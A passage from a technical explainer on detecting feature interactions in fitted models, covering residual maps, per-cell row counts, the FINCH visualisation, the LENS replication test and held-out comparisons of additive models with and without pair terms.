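| | x2 below 0 | x2 above 0 |
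|---|---|---|
| x1 above 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| x1 below 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With 400 held-out rows and noise of variance 1, each mean has a standard error of about 0.11, so the pattern is clear. A plot of the residuals against x1 or x2 alone would be flat because each row and column of the table averages zero.

If the noise variance were 42.1, equal to the variance of f, the standard error would be 0.65, too large for the pattern to be visible. A flat residual map from a few hundred noisy rows therefore doesn't rule out an interaction.

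Residuals over the displayed pair can also cancel when averaged across the held inputs. The next table uses the running example again, with the original switch, which is on in 40% of rows. It shows the expected mean residual in the two quarters where x1 and x2 have the same sign. In the other two quarters, the expected mean residual has the opposite sign.

| Fitted model | Result of LENS for x1 and x2 | All rows | Switch off | Switch on |
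|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 4·x1·x2·x3 (perfect) | kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 + 1.6·x1·x2 (ignores x3) | kept | 0 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| x1 | not kept | +0.4 | 0 | +1.0 |

For the model that ignores x3, replication succeeds and the residual map over all rows is blank, but both of its slices are wrong. The error shows up only when the analyst splits the rows by the switch. An analyst checking a conditioned surface should therefore average the residuals of rows close to the held values. All rows are relevant to an averaged surface, but if the map is blank, the analyst should also split the rows by inputs that might matter and map the residuals again.

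### Counting rows, and using only real ones

A residual map should show the number of rows in each cell, because residuals exist only where there are rows. If 5,000 rows are spread evenly over a 20 × 20 grid, each cell has about 12, and its mean outcome has a standard error of 0.29 times the noise standard deviation. On a 5 × 5 grid, each cell has 200 rows and the standard error falls to 0.07 times the noise standard deviation. Residuals are therefore better mapped on a coarser grid than the one used for predictions.

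For a conditioned surface, the count should include only rows near the held values. With the rare switch, 100 of the 5,000 rows have x3 = 1, or one row for every four cells of the fine grid, so greying out the cells without nearby rows would leave most of that slice blank. A count of all rows in each cell would hide this problem, as it would hide the problem with warm days in a heatmap held at 1 January.

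Counts show where f̂ has support from data, but f̂ can still be wrong there, since even well-filled cells had biased residuals in the examples above.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) explains the prediction for one case by averaging the model's predictions over real rows that resemble it, rather than over artificial rows. For bike rentals on a winter weekend, it plots average predicted rentals by hour, first over all rows, then over weekend rows, then over winter weekend rows. Each group contains at least the 50 most similar rows and at least 5% of the data, so some rows may not be very similar to the case. Strips of colour below and beside the curve show how the group is distributed.

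FINCH uses real rows, whose outcomes are known, so it can draw the average outcome as a dotted line over the average prediction. For 30-year-old women on the Titanic, this line showed that the model underestimated survival in every class. FINCH can also draw the same plot before training, with outcomes in place of predictions.

Averages over real rows mix the effect of the displayed input with the effects of inputs that vary with it, as with the near copies discussed earlier. Kleinau and colleagues suggest that FINCH's curve for passenger class differs from partial dependence because first-class passengers were probably privileged in other ways too. FINCH can be used to check whether predictions match outcomes for a group, but it doesn't isolate what one input does in f̂. Three of the five machine-learning experts who tried the software used its views of outcomes and spread to check their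 results on a dataset of diabetes risk factors.

Gao and Sun made the same kind of comparison for the strongest interaction in their insurance data. Both of their models predicted unusually many claims for new cars of brand B12. The first model predicted a rate 2.3 times what the separate effects of age and brand implied. Averages from the raw data confirmed this most striking cell of the heatmap. Among new cars, B12 had 0.45 claims per policy-year, while the other brands had between 0.10 and 0.19. Once B12 cars were no longer new, their rate was only 0.08.

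### Adding the interaction explicitly

The most direct way to test an interaction is to fit an additive model with and without a term for the suspected pair and compare the errors on held-out rows.

For the function 10·x1 + 5·x2 + 2·x1·x2, adding the x1·x2 term lowers the expected squared error by 0.44, as before. With a noise variance of 1 and 400 held-out rows, this drop is about six standard errors. With a noise variance of 42.1 and 1,000 held-out rows, it is only 1.6 standard errors, even if the model has the right coefficient. An unchanged error may therefore mean that there is no interaction or that the test is too weak to detect it.

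On the insurance data, Gao and Sun added the pairs that LENS kept (12 on average) to an additive model. This closed 45% of the gap in held-out error between the additive model and XGBoost, and adding all 36 pairs did only slightly better. With 20,000 policies per model, XGBoost predicted worse than the additive model. Adding the pairs that LENS kept (6.6 on average) to the additive model produced a better model than either, and a better one than adding the same number of the strongest pairs without a replication test.

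Two credit datasets gave the opposite result. XGBoost predicted no better than the additive model on either. On one of them, adding all 253 pairs raised the held-out loss from 0.551 to 0.592. LENS kept 23 pairs on that dataset without the floor, and these also raised the loss. With the floor, it kept two, and the loss didn't change. Heatmaps of the XGBoost model would still have shown interactions for most pairs.

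Adding a pair term can lower held-out error even when the two inputs don't interact. In one simulation with three true interactions, FAST kept adding pairs while the validation error improved and stopped only at its limit of 20, so 17 of the pairs were false. Most of its false pairs in these tests included an input with a curved main effect that the additive part had not fully fitted, and the pair term fitted the rest of the curve. The analyst should first give the additive model enough flexibility to fit each input's own curve. If a pair term still lowers the error on fresh rows after that, it is much more likely to reflect a real interaction.
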